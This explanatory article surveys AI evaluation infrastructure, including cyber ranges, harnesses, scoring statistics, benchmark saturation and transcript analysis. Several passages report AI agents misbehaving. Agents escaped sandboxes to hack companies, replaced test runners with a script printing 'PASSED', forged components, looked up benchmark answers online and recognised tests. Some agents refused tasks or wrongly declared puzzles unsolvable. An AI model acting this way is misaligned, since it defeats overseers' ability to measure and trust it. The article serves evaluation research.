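# Evaluation, audit and safety infrastructure in machine learning, and whether it keeps pace with capabilities

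## The claim and how it can be tested

AI evaluation uses planned procedures to find out what an AI system can do and what it tends to do. Companies evaluate their own models before selling them, universities and non-profits publish tests that anyone can run, and since 2023 several governments have employed technical staff to do evaluations. People have also developed software to run the tests, audits of models and the companies that make them, and methods for arguing from a score to a conclusion such as "safe enough to release". Most of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time.

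The oldest piece of this equipment is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers in speech recognition, translation and computer vision have compared their systems on shared test sets for decades. The best-known case is probably the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories from 2010. Those test sets showed whether a new method beat an old one. From 2023, developers and governments also tested for dangerous capabilities, where a high score is a cause for concern. Before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, it encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). That same month it founded what is now the AI Security Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs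 a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries. Ten national and regional institutes belong to a network that formed in 2024 and finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### A weak claim and a strong one

The people who make AI systems more capable often work beside the people who build the tests, and sometimes they are the same people. This suggests a reassuring claim, that progress in capabilities brings with it new ways to check it. The weak form of the claim is only that people are building such checks. The strong form is that checking grows as fast as capability, so that a statement about this year's best model is no harder to test than one about last year's.

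The weak form is true and needs little evidence. The AI Security Institute says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The strong form is harder to establish. A new toolkit or institute supports only the weak form, and some evidence for the weak form also counts against the strong one. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI brought nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments to a workshop in Seoul. Its write-up, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists new work such as tamper-resistant safeguards and a proposal for what should trigger a safety review. It also lists evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power a model gets in real use, and "benchmarks whose expert graders the models have already overtaken".

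The phrase "model claims" covers two things. People make claims about a model, such as that it scores 71% on some test, refuses dangerous requests, or is fit for release. Models also produce claims, in the form of proofs, bug reports and summaries of papers. Checking a claim about a model requires experiments on the model. Someone can check a proof written by a model without studying the model, by running the proof through a proof checker, a program that verifies each step. The two kinds of checking sometimes overlap. A model's account of its own reasoning is a claim both by a model and about one, and when human graders can no longer follow a model's answers, a benchmark can't produce a score until someone finds another way to check them.

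### From a claim to a decision

A developer releasing a model might claim that "this model cannot help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack", and a minister or a hospital's security chief might rely on that claim. Six links connect the claim to their reliance on it: a task set, a harness, a score, an inference, an outside check and a decision. Each depends on different infrastructure, and strength in one does not make up for failure in another.

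Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the AI Security Institute's 95 narrow cyber tasks, which cover skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography at four levels of difficulty. Many tests of this kind are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden string. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute wanted more than puzzles because they were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that a real defender would do. So the institute built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to string many steps together. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. The institute's hardest range to date, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

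The second link is the harness, the software that gives tasks to a model, runs its actions, scores the results and keeps the logs. It also holds the scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop that let a model act as an agent. To test this claim, the harness must let the model carry out attacks while isolating it from real systems. The AI Security Institute published the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit for this purpose in August 2025. Isolation can fail. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Harness settings, such as the limit on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), also affect results. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run in one set of its cyber tests and up to 50 million in another.

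According to Digital Watch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level single tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. Yet GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in only 2 of 10 attempts, so skill at single tasks did not guarantee success at the whole exercise. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

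If a model can break into a network with no human help, an amateur has little to contribute beyond starting it, so the claim looks very hard to defend for GPT-6.2 Astra as the institute tested it. But the institute tested it with its cyber safeguards off, in a simulation with no security team on watch, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 points out. A claim about the public version would also need evidence about how well the safeguards hold. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's own warning that its earlier evidence did not show how such capabilities "will perform against defended enterprise systems".

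A failed test supports a much weaker conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy does not establish that it cannot help an amateur, because the testers may not have elicited its best performance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, note that outside parties have reportedly used scaffolding to bring out greater cyber capabilities than pre-release testing had found. The range also tests a model alone, while the claim is about a model working with a person. Testing that claim calls for an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with, say, only an internet connection. The infrastructure for this link consists of such studies, threat models that spell out how an attack would go, and safety cases, which are structured written arguments, with evidence,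 that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The fifth link is a check by someone other than the model's developer. The institute does this for OpenAI's models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records a joint evaluation by the British and American governments of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Audits of the companies extend the check from models to safety practices. These checks have little legal backing in Britain, where the institute has no power to compel a company to share a model and, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, relies on goodwill.

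The final step is the decision to release, restrict or stop. Many developers have written policies for it, which usually follow the pattern described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Evaluations show whether a model is nearing a capability threshold, the threshold calls for tighter security and safeguards, and development or deployment halts if those are not enough. These policies link evaluation results to decisions on paper, but it is doubtful how firmly they do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded such policies against risk-management principles from industries like aviation and nuclear power. The best policy, Anthropic's, scored 34% and the median was 18%, with commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do. Governments also influence release decisions. In summer 2026 OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted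 partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. Evaluation results can also prompt action by defenders. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that after the Zero Energy result Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

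### Five measures of keeping pace

Capability and checking have no common unit, so nobody can compare their growth rates directly. But the strong form of the claim has consequences we can test. If checking keeps pace, the chain should keep working as models improve, and five measures show whether it does.

One is separation, meaning whether tests can still distinguish the strongest models from each other. A benchmark is saturated when those models all score near the ceiling. Zero Energy sharply separates GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but it does not separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, at least by success rate. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that the institute built Zero Energy after Mythos Preview became, in April 2026, the first model to finish The Last Ones, and that it had expected the new test to hold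 "for a lot longer".

The second measure, meaning, is whether a score reflects the ability or trait that people take it to reflect. The technical name is construct validity. Separation is of little use without it, because a test can rank models clearly for years and still measure something other than what its users care about, such as skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

The third standard is timing, meaning that the evidence has to exist before the decision it should inform. The GPT-5.6 preview meets this standard because the assessment came before the general release. Kimi K3 partly meets it, since NIST's assessment describes the model as already released but the publication of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as still days away. The standard is also getting harder to meet. The AI Security Institute observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier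 AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test that finishes the week before release may therefore be too late to inform the decision that mattered, which was whether to deploy the model inside the company.

The fourth measure, outside checking, is whether people other than the developer can access the model, examine the method and publish what they find. Governments can make this harder. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but did not release it to the public, as Hiscott and colleagues reported. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI systems are getting more powerful* calls for the American testing centre to publish a public tier of evaluations alongside its classified ones. Outside checkers also need a method as well as access, but according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier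 AI development?*, no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

The fifth is resources, meaning the money, people and computing power that go into checking compared with capability work. It is the easiest to quantify but probably the weakest guide, because it measures inputs, while the other four concern outputs. Running a proof checker, for example, takes far less effort than finding the proof, and a field with many such tools could keep up on a small budget. Resources also affect what a result means when a shortage spoils the test, as happens if evaluators run a model on a fraction of the computing power that its users will give it.

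### The evaluation gap

Much of the case against the strong form of the claim comes from the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues write that "Reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", and they list this among the main developments of 2025. They attribute it to models more often distinguishing a test from real use and more often exploiting loopholes in evaluations. Either behavior could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed until after release. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

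These two findings bear on the claim differently. The gap means that test results can mislead at a given moment, but it could have been wider five years ago, in which case checking might be catching up. One study that the report cites shows how the gap arises. Researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Neither the gap nor this study shows a change over time. The sentence containing "has become harder" does describe a change, and it contradicts the strong form of the claim. In the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Bengio describes a gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to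 implement effective safeguards", which is a wider complaint and not specifically about testing.

The report also offers plenty of support for the weak form. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a dedicated "evaluation science" is taking shape. However, the report's evidence stops before December 2025, and its evidence on cyber security soon became outdated. It attributed the limits of autonomous attacks to systems that "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", but two months after publication Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones. A government test range revealed that change sooner than a yearly survey could have. Even so, the newer evidence has not reversed the verdict. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute, which has good reason to think well of evaluation, wrote that capability progress had "outpaced several practices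 used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems".

Lee Tiedrich proposes a remedy in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), published on the OECD.AI blog in her own name and not the OECD's. As a senior adviser to the report, she is not an independent second source. She wants evaluators to (1) balance common standards against local languages and uses; (2) test throughout a system's life; (3) build up a supply of qualified examiners and of ways to report results; (4) fit the tests to each actor, from the developer of a model to the firm that deploys it; and (5) develop evaluations through a process that draws on many countries and builds on existing work. The second step directly addresses the problem of timing, and the third would help outsiders. Tiedrich does not address resources, including who should pay. She also does not discuss models that recognise a test,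 the first reason Bengio and colleagues gave for why testing has become harder.

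## Running a test and reading its score

Scoring an AI agent takes a lot of infrastructure, and a mistake at any step, from loading a task to adding up the results, can change the score. A reader who sees only "80%" can't spot the mistake. The best chance of finding it is to read the transcripts that the harness saves, which record everything the model wrote and did in each attempt.

### One task from start to finish

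SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks drawn from open-source projects. The agent gets a copy of a project and a written request for a change, and it passes if the changed program satisfies tests that the agent cannot see. In one task, the agent must extend vuls, a security scanner, to list the applications installed on a Mac.

The harness loads the task by fetching the instruction, the hidden tests and a container, a sealed-off software environment holding the project as it stood before the change. In the vuls task, the instruction left out a rule the agent needed to pass a hidden test. The test supplied an application stored as "Sample.app" whose name the scanner could not read, and it expected the answer "Sample", but the instruction didn't say to drop the ".app" ending. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that none of their five systems solved the task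 until the instruction included this rule, and then all five did.

Such faults are common. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. Dan and colleagues later repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the set. Their figure is higher partly because it counts any edit to a task's own files, including 223 tasks in which they changed only grading files, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. Some faults lower scores by failing correct work that doesn't meet an unstated requirement. Others raise scores by passing incorrect work. In one task, the tests checked so little of a new storage feature that a version that stored nothing would have passed.

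Next the harness starts the container, with limits on memory, processor time and network access. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages, which somewhat changed what the test measured. Sometimes the environment does not work at all. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, when it tested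 its o3 and o4-mini models.

An open network connection can let a model look up the answer, because the real fix for each task is already public. With network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25 of those. When the coding-tool company Cursor blocked such access, an earlier Claude model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Once the environment is ready, the scaffold sends the model the instruction and a description of its tools. The model replies with a command, the harness runs it in the container and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits its work or runs out of time or tokens. A poor scaffold can waste a good model's effort. For example, the simple scaffold mini-swe-agent kills any command that takes longer than 30 seconds, which makes slow test suites hard to run.

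The scorer then checks what the agent did, regardless of what it reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent says "Your flight has been booked", and the scorer should look for a reservation in the airline's database. SWE-Bench Pro's original scorer had two weaknesses, according to Dan and colleagues. It could not apply its tests if the agent had edited one of the same files, and Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way. It also ran inside the container the agent had just used, so an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version copies the agent's changes into a fresh container and scores them there. This exposed several agents that had forged a software component when they could not download the real one.

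Many tasks can't be checked mechanically, so evaluators often use a second model as the grader. El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the score then inherits the grader's biases and failures.

Even adding up the results can go wrong. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, was able to compare the stated score with the task-by-task file for 41 runs on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and two did not match. One had a stated score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as a failure.

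### How far the setup moves a score

Estimates of the scaffold's effect vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for xAI's Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified when the company's own scaffold replaced a public one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a swing of 27 points for GPT-4o on a customer-service benchmark. But that experiment used 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and another model's score moved by 13 points when it was rerun with nothing changed. Dan and colleagues have firmer evidence, from three models that each attempted all 642 tasks under three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for a weaker model, Inkling.

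Bulut separates the model's influence from the scaffold's with a method from educational testing. The log-odds that an agent solves a task equal the model's ability, plus a contribution from the scaffold, plus a term for their pairing, minus the task's difficulty. Across 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes it nearly impossible to tell a good model from a good scaffold. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds properly overlapped, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. Those shares are imprecise, but the model's share was even larger, at 91%, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has far more overlap.

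The model usually matters most when a leaderboard mixes strong and weak models. Between two models of similar strength, a scaffold effect of a few points can still decide the order. On some benchmarks, the order is hardly stable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests agents on reproducing the results of research papers, but only 0.15, with wide uncertainty, on Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) had similarly found that on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with one browser scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

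The token limit also matters, especially in tests of dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the 32-step cyber range The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, and that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. If a model's success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, its score is a lower bound on what it can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that going beyond the usual published limits helped a good deal in cyber security and hard mathematics, but much less in health questions and software engineering.

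Extra reasoning did not reliably help the models of 2025. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lower. AISI has since found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. This counts against the idea that evaluation keeps pace with capabilities, because an evaluator who holds the token limit fixed from year to year will underestimate each new model by more than the last.

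### The shared tools

Shared harnesses save each team from building all this from scratch. One of the most widely used is the LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, which runs different language models on many question sets through one interface. Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) added a common set of benchmarks with several measures besides accuracy, and it publishes results for individual questions. Both tools standardized the testing of models that answer in text. Kapoor and colleagues point out that testing agents requires more, because agents operate browsers and command lines and may use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one attempt.

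A model's score on a test can depend on the harness, the software that runs the test. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Eval Ever* that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with one harness and 48.8 with another. Harnesses differ in details that seem trivial. One may compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A to D, while another lets the model write an answer and then tries to extract its choice from the text.

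The AI Security Institute (AISI) released its own harness, *Inspect*, in spring 2024. It lets an evaluator assemble a test from interchangeable parts, namely a dataset, a solver that serves as the scaffold, tools and a scorer, and it includes a log viewer. Socket's *inspect-ai* page lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also runs its evaluations in Inspect. AISI has kept adding to the kit. In autumn 2026 it added optstop, which does more runs where a result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

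The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, based at Princeton, compares agents by cost as well as accuracy. Its harness accepts almost any scaffold, records the cost of each model call and spreads runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts weeks of testing to hours. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. They also found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, so two evaluators can use the same name and settings and still test different models.

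These tools all save their results in incompatible formats. Every Eval Ever, a project of researchers in the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format and converters for EleutherAI, HELM and Inspect logs. Its public collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by mid-2026. A record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and whether higher scores are better, but much of this information is missing. Averaged over the collection's 31 reporting formats, only 23% of records include the token limit.

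Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results question by question. They couldn't compare results on one benchmark because the same recipe now selected different examples. On another, the official record for one model contained only empty answers, each scored zero, whereas the rerun produced text. A common format lets researchers see such discrepancies, but they still can't recover settings that nobody recorded.

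### How precise a score is

Suppose a model solves 80% of 200 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool, because people are interested in a skill that extends beyond the tasks in the test. The standard error measures how far the score typically differs from the model's true success rate on the whole pool. For pass-or-fail tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, each way, from 74.5% to 85.5%.

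That calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. Often they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs in one program, and a model that fails one task in a group is more likely to fail the others. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The standard error grows by the square root of 3, to 4.9 points, and the interval widens to about 9.6 points either way. The 200 tasks then provide only as much information as about 67 independent ones. The standard error can grow even more on real benchmarks. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled it.

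Most readers want to compare two models, and they can easily do this more precisely by matching the results task by task. Suppose a second model scores 76% on the same 200 tasks. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, their variances add, and the interval on the 4-point difference is 8.1 points either way. But the models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Say that both solve 140 tasks, neither solves 28, the first alone solves 20 and the second alone solves 12. Only the 32 tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't help show which model is better.

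The paired calculation scores each task +1 if only the first model solves it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The average is 8/200, or 4 points. The variance of these scores is 32/200 − 0.04² = 0.158, which gives a standard error of √(0.158/200) = 2.8 points and an interval of about 5.5 points either way, so the difference could still be zero. If the same pattern continued, about 380 tasks would exclude zero, compared with about 820 without pairing.

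Dan and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 under two scaffolds by pairing the results on each task. The model solved 15 tasks only under the first scaffold and 21 only under the second. The first therefore scored 0.9 points lower, but the interval for the difference runs from −2.8 to +0.9, so the data do not show that either scaffold is better. Anyone with the task-by-task results can do this calculation, which is a good reason to publish them.

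The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in 12 out of 12 attempts, which gives a standard error of zero and wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more accurate at the extremes, runs from about 76% to 100%. This interval applies only to the model's success rate on this one range, and twelve attempts at one task are little evidence of how it would perform on other networks.

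Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one attempt per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Averaging several attempts per task helps up to a point. In Miller's example, where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two attempts per task reduce the score's variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

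These formulas also don't account for a faulty scorer or a tight memory limit, which can bias a score no matter how many tasks the benchmark has. Anthropic therefore recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

### Reading the transcripts

A score records how often an agent failed, and the transcript can show why. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 "capture the flag" puzzles by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several tended to declare hard puzzles unsolvable and give up. The scaffold's instructions required a tool call on every turn, but two agents made one less than half the time. The pass rate does not distinguish these failures from a lack of skill, although a refusal is no evidence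 about skill and better instructions might have prevented some of the others.

Kapoor and colleagues examined 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. In eight of the successes, the agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Reading transcripts also helps distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. An agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero, and some agents booked flights with the wrong card. On an airline customer-service benchmark, the review revealed that a scaffold supplied with the benchmark contained some of the test cases. The team had to discard the results of those runs, which it had already paid for.

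Many transcripts in the AISI study were as long as a novel, so people can read only a sample. CAISI judged it infeasible to check every transcript for cheating by hand, so it used models to search them. The AI Security Institute has since found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations. The institute and a company called Meridian Labs built *Inspect Scout*, an open-source tool that runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts. Each scanner looks for one thing, such as refusals, calls to tools that do not exist, or signs that a model has identified the task as a test. The tool reads logs from Inspect and several other systems.

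AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes how to use the tool. Evaluators decide what they want to know, organise the transcripts and read some of them by hand. They then narrow the question to signals that a scanner could find, write the scanner and compare its results with human labels before relying on them. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains that the American centre contributed to the method, so the two governments now share a procedure as well as a harness.

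The comparison with human labels is essential because model reviewers are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. In the SWE-Bench Pro repair, where models did much of the final screening, the audits flagged 200 tasks, but engineers rejected the complaint in 45 of them. In OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, the models were too lenient. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, while panels of five engineers found 249. The largest disagreement was over tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

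Still, model reviewers found faults that were hard to find otherwise. When Dan and colleagues had a model study failed attempts, it flagged 39 tasks whose instructions and tests had already passed inspection. Some faults appear only when an agent is good enough to write a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Better agents therefore expose more of a benchmark's errors. They also reduce the work of finding them, but repairing SWE-Bench Pro still took 23 engineers 404 hours.

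## How benchmarks stop telling models apart

A benchmark with sound tasks, a good harness and careful statistics can still be useless for comparing the strongest models if they all do well on it. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, had reached that point by 2025. According to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so only five problems separated first place from fifth.

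Scores that close can hide large differences. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) reports that Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scored 98.6% on MATH-500, which would have put it among those five. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of much harder expert-written questions, it scored 11.2%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. Agarwal and Jain found no published MATH-500 or MMLU score for any of the four frontier models in their survey.

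### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measured how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks. They drew mainly on 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and required each benchmark to have a clear scoring method and a reasonably current leaderboard. The benchmarks ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years.

By their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically alike and also close to the highest score the benchmark allows. Their index uses the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅:

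S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the gap, √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/m). Normally m would be n, the number of test items, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n. If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. The researchers call an index of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high".

On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated (0.7 or more), including 14 in the "very high" category. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

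These figures depend heavily on using the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90% on a test with 1,000 items. The square root of 1,000 is 31.6, so the standard error is √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10)/31.6) = 0.072. R is then 0.02/0.072 = 0.28, and S is about 0.93, or "very high". If the calculation uses all 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.0128, R is 1.56 and S is about 0.09, or "low".

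Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the true sizes the largest would seem far less saturated than the rest. But the square root discards a lot of information, treating 1,000 items as if they were 32. Some discount makes sense when items are related, though this one is extreme. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. Even so, its 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, while the square root counts them as 98.

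In the paper's sensitivity table, switching to the true size left only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) in the same one of the five categories. A larger m can only lower the index, so every benchmark that changed category moved down. The ranking was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. So the study is decent evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weak evidence for its headline finding that nearly half are saturated.

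Using the true size still would not fix the categories. MATH-500 would get an index of about 0.14, or "low", even though its top five models all scored above 98%. By the usual 95% standard, a gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to any S above about 0.02, does not count as a real difference. So neither MATH-500 nor the invented test separates its first model from its fifth, whichever size one uses. A paired comparison of the task-by-task results might, but the index uses only total scores.

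The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark counts as saturated even when models bunch together at low scores. Scores of 22% and 20% on 1,000 items give an index of 0.96, higher than for 92% and 90%. Akhtar and colleagues call such a low-scoring cluster "stagnation" and note that a new kind of model may break it up. Their count of 29 does not separate stagnation from saturation near the maximum score, although a stagnant benchmark may have plenty of room to measure progress.

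### What seems to protect a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues tested several properties that people expect to protect a benchmark from saturation. Larger test sets had lower saturation, but this follows partly from the formula for the saturation index. If the top and fifth-highest scores are 92% and 90%, the index is 0.98 for a test with 100 items and 0.78 for one with 10,000. Age had a weaker effect than the paper's abstract suggests. The average index rose from 0.51 for the youngest group of benchmarks to 0.60 for the oldest, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age was still one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included many properties.

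Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Some, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, had resisted saturation for years. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the experts. Multilingual tests also looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Open-ended questions saturated about as much as multiple choice.

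The most surprising result is that keeping the test data private did not help prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone is not enough, which may well be true. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have detected only a very large effect and cannot show that secrecy is useless.

### Why scores rise

A high score may mean that models have mastered the task, in which case saturation is good news. But test items may also have leaked into the training data, so that the model has memorised the answers. Or developers may have trained the model on material that resembles the test, which teaches it the test's format more than the underlying skill. Akhtar and colleagues cite work showing that some models learned to pick the right option on multiple-choice tests without using the question. They suspect that older benchmarks are more saturated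 because developers have repeatedly optimised against a fixed test, but their data cannot establish the cause.

Some faulty benchmark items test for a requirement that the task doesn't state. A model can pass them if it knows the requirement from its training, so a benchmark with many such items rewards memory.

This seems to have happened to SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks come from bug reports and change requests in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks from an earlier benchmark. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

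OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for a change to the code-checking tool pylint imported a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One such task described a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

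The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they can't be solved without the missing information, a model that lacks it could score at most about 84%. Yet in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 95%, according to Digital Applied (2026), which tabulates figures from Anthropic's system card for the model. It failed about 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones.

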